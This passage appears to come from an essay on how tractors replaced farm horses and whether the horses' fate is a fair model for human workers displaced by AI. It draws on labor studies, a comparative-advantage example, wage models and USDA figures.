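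The land that had fed the horses was much easier to put to another use. Horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Farm horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

The switch to tractors was good for people buying food but hard on many farmers, because feed for horses had been a major market for their crops. Ellenberg cites an estimate that draft animals normally ate 68 percent of the country's oats and 45 percent of its hay. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the land no longer needed for feed almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices, adding to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s and to the pressure for government support.

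## Whether the fate of horses is a fair model for human workers

Tractors displaced people as well as horses, so American farming allows a direct comparison between the two. Early in the twentieth century, farms employed close to half of the country's workers along with 22 million work animals, according to USDA's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. There was almost no other work for the animals. People could move into other jobs, but the change was hard on many who were already adults when tractors arrived.

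### What happened to farm workers

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved at least 3.44 billion hours of farm labor a year, compared with doing the work with horses. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is the labor of 1.72 million people, or 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The estimate is deliberately low. It excludes labor saved at harvest after 1944, although tractors pulled and powered many of the new harvesting machines. Of the 1.7 billion hours a year that tractors saved by 1944, farmers would have spent 760 million caring for draft animals.

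The share of Americans living on farms fell from 39 percent in 1900 to 5 percent in 1970, according to the USDA. If people had been as limited as horses, this would have left a large part of the population without work. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that jobs and real wages in industrial countries have risen fairly steadily since the mid-nineteenth century. Some farmers took other work without moving. In 1945, 27 percent of farmers had jobs off the farm.

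Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, matched the 1910 census records of individual men in the Midwest with their records from 1930 and 1940. The matched records show what happened to particular people, which national figures cannot. Prosperous farms may have bought tractors first, so in a simple comparison the effects of prosperity could look like the effects of tractors. Eisner therefore predicted each county's number of tractors from the wheat, rye and hay it grew in 1910, since early tractors suited those crops.

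Men who worked in agriculture in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930, and more likely to have left the labor force altogether, if tractors had spread through their county. They did not move away in large numbers. Boys under 18 who lived on farms in these counties, by contrast, were more likely to be working in agriculture twenty years later. By 1940 they also had lower wages and less schooling than similar boys from counties with fewer tractors, but more income from other sources, so it is unclear whether they were better off.

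Eisner reports that the method does poorly on a standard check of whether the three crops give consistent answers, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Leaving the labor force could also mean a comfortable retirement. But Eisner describes a study of telephone operators by Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) that found a similar split between generations. Operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switching were often out of work or in lower-paid jobs ten years later, while younger people found other openings.

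Breeders stopped producing young horses while grown horses went on working, whereas among people the young adapted and many older workers dropped out. The labor economist Ewan Clague predicted in 1935 that "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death." *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) quotes this remark and notes that such fears arose partly from the tractor.

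Being able to learn another job was little help to displaced workers when few employers were hiring, as during the Great Depression. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, used the slope of the land to predict where farmers would mechanize, since large machines work best on level ground. Mechanized areas lost farm jobs and residents in the 1930s, and many of the people who left went to poorer farms where they could at least grow food. The link between level land and migration appeared only during the Depression.

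### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Economists often answer fears of technological unemployment by pointing to the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. They argue that better machines make goods cheaper, so people buy more of them, and producing the extra goods takes more labor. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that machines may do the extra work too. They suggest that someone in the early 1900s could have cited decades of rising horse numbers and dismissed worries about horses being replaced as the "lump of equine labor fallacy." Demand for transport kept growing after that, but engines rather than horses met it.

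Mokyr and colleagues explain that nineteenth-century machines did not end human work because they could replace only a few human activities, and because they created new industries and jobs for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. The economists concede that machines able to reason, see and hear might be different. But they also rely on comparative advantage, which would apply however good machines became. Even if a machine is better at every task, a worker has a comparative advantage in a task if he or she gives up less other output to do it than the machine would. They therefore expect most workers to still have useful things to do.

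Horses had a comparative advantage too, as *learning more from horse employment history* shows with an invented example. In one day, a horse or a tractor can do either of the following (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile):

| | Plowing | Hauling | Hauling given up per acre plowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

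The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing because it gives up less hauling for each acre it plows. Suppose a farmer has three acres to plow and can sell any amount of hauling. If the tractor does all the plowing, it needs three-fifths of the day and has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor needs only two-fifths of the day and can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles of hauling, worth $1 a day at a profit of 10 cents per ton-mile. Its comparative advantage doesn't depend on its upkeep, but the farmer keeps it if upkeep is 80 cents a day and gets rid of it if upkeep is $1.20.

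A better tractor can make the horse more or less valuable. If the tractor could haul 100 ton-miles a day, each acre the horse plowed would free the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10. But if cheap hauling by tractors and trucks cut the profit per ton-mile by more than half, the horse would be worth less than before. If the tractor could instead plow ten acres a day but haul no more than before, each acre the horse plowed would free up only 5 ton-miles.

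Comparative advantage thus ensures that a worker can do something useful, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark argues that there was always some wage at which English horses could have stayed in work, but that it was too low to pay for their feed. Mokyr and colleagues partly accept that this applies to people, since they think governments may have to supplement some workers' wages.

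A commenter on *learning more from horse employment history* asked why the value of a horse's work fell faster than the cost of keeping it if tractors also made feed cheaper (the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930). The post's author answered that tractors did not lower the other costs of keeping a horse. The rise in farm wages in the 1940s supports this answer.

Another reader suggested that horses had become less productive off the farm because cities rebuilt their roads for cars. Someone who mostly deals with colleagues at work might likewise become less productive if AI systems replaced most of those colleagues.

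AI could lower the cost of living for people more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping horses. The post acknowledges that this weakens the analogy. Cheaper goods help workers only if wages do not fall faster than prices, and economic models differ on whether they would.

### Models of wages when machines can do human work

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, describes and disputes a model by Matthew Barnett in which AI can replace human labor at the same rate in every task. Adding AI systems is then like adding workers. If labor grows but capital, such as buildings and equipment, does not, each worker adds less to output and wages fall. Under the common assumption that capital earns a third of income, eight times as much labor with no new capital would halve wages. New investment would eventually restore them, but this could take a long time, and a shortage of good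 factory sites could keep wages lower permanently.

Tabarrok objects that AI will not replace people at the same rate in every task. An AI system might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. People could then specialize in the tasks where AI has the smallest lead, and more AI would raise each person's output. Tabarrok recognizes that this does not guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people produce could fall by more than their output rises. But new technology and investment would also make people more productive, and the owners of AI would spend some of their income on human services. Barnett agrees that faster innovation could more than offset the downward pressure on wages.

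Tabarrok thinks horses fared worse than people because engines outperformed them by about the same amount at every job, and because horses cannot use technology. The first claim is wrong about farming, where horses remained better at cultivating corn until general-purpose tractors arrived. The second is also too strong, since canals, rails and reapers had made horses more productive. A comparative advantage in some tasks therefore protects a worker only while machines are poor or expensive at those tasks. Tabarrok's own worst case is similar, with fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence replacing many workers without adding much to economic growth.

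In the comments on *learning more from horse employment history*, the author outlines a model in which wages depend on a race between two kinds of technology. Some output comes from people working with equipment, and the rest comes from fully automated machinery:

Y = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

Y is total output, L is human labor, K_h is the equipment people use and K_r is the automated machinery. A_h and A_r measure how productive the two methods are, and α is labor's share of the income from the first method, usually taken to be two-thirds. Investors put their money wherever it earns the most. As automated machinery improves, they spend less on equipment for people, and this lowers wages. With α at two-thirds, the model implies:

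wage growth = 1.5 × growth of A_h − 0.5 × growth of A_r

In the model, if the technology that helps people improves by 2 percent a year and automated machinery improves by 10 percent, wages fall by 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years. Wages hold steady if the technology that helps people improves by 3.3 percent a year, and rise if it improves faster. The author guesses that the technology that helped horses hardly improved between 1910 and 1960. The model leaves out any preference for human work, because both methods of production make the same product.

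### Human service, ownership and political power

That preference is the main reason Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect human labor to last. People go to plays and sporting events to see what other people can do, and they value the company of a good bartender, coach or therapist. Horses also kept the jobs that required a horse, such as racing and pony rides, but these were far too few to replace the lost work. The comparison probably understates the demand for people, since the customers are also people. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubt that this demand will be enough to employ everyone in the long run.

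They also listed things machines could not yet do in 2015, such as clearing a restaurant table or coming up with useful new ideas in most fields. They expected these limits to protect workers for at least a decade. This protection is weaker than a preference for human company, because better machines can remove it, as they did for horses.

Ownership could protect people even if their labor lost its value. Leontief had made this point by imagining horses that owned stocks. Brynjolfsson and McAfee propose a "robot dividend" modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly sum. In 2014 the payment was $1,884, far too little to replace a wage. Most people could not live on what they own now, either. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 percent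 of all wealth.

Voting, which Leontief had raised, could change that distribution. Alaskans approved their fund by two to one. But political help does not always reach the workers whom machines displace. Under the New Deal in the 1930s, the federal government paid farmers to reduce production. Boone and Wilse-Samson cite research finding that more people left the areas where these payments were higher, and Eisner cites studies finding that farmers bought tractors much faster in those years. The payments helped people who owned or ran farms, while many laborers had to leave.

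Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt. Mokyr and colleagues describe the English Swing riots of 1830–32, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines, as one of the few cases where political action slowed mechanization. Revolts and votes give people a chance to avoid the horses' fate, but do not make their labor more valuable to employers.

### How suddenly replacement could come

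In December 2025, Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used horses to argue that steady technical progress can lead to sudden replacement. Jones wrote that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. According to USDA census figures, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by only 60 percent in that period, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. A fall of nearly 90 percent took about four decades, from 25.2 million in 1920 to just under 3 million in 1959. Horses off farms cannot explain the difference, because most of them were gone by the mid-1920s.

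Jones's argument works better for a single farm or occupation than for the whole country. A corn farm needed almost all its horses until tractors could do every job, and then it could replace the whole team at once. The national decline was slower because tractors became able to do every job at different times on different farms, and because many farmers kept the horses they already had. Human jobs vary even more than farms do, so AI could replace some occupations abruptly while total employment fell slowly. But companies can copy software far faster than factories could build tractors, so the change could take less time than for horses.

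### Employment and wages since 1983

Leontief's warning about computers has not come true for employment as a whole. US unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak, according to *learning more from horse employment history*. In 2019 it fell to its lowest rate since the 1960s. Median real wages did not fall as Leontief had feared, but as of 2025 they were not much higher than in 1979. That comparison uses the earnings of men who work full time, so it leaves out women's pay.

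This record is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a later decline, any more than the horses' even longer record could in 1910.

Leontief also expected workers to stop taking the gains from technology as leisure, but working hours continued to fall in many countries. Mokyr and colleagues report that average annual hours per worker in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by about 75 between 2000 and the mid-2010s, though by less in the United States. In the United States, people who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained less than one. Mokyr and colleagues attribute part of the widening gap in working hours to less-skilled workers losing work, which is closer to the involuntary leisure that Leontief feared.
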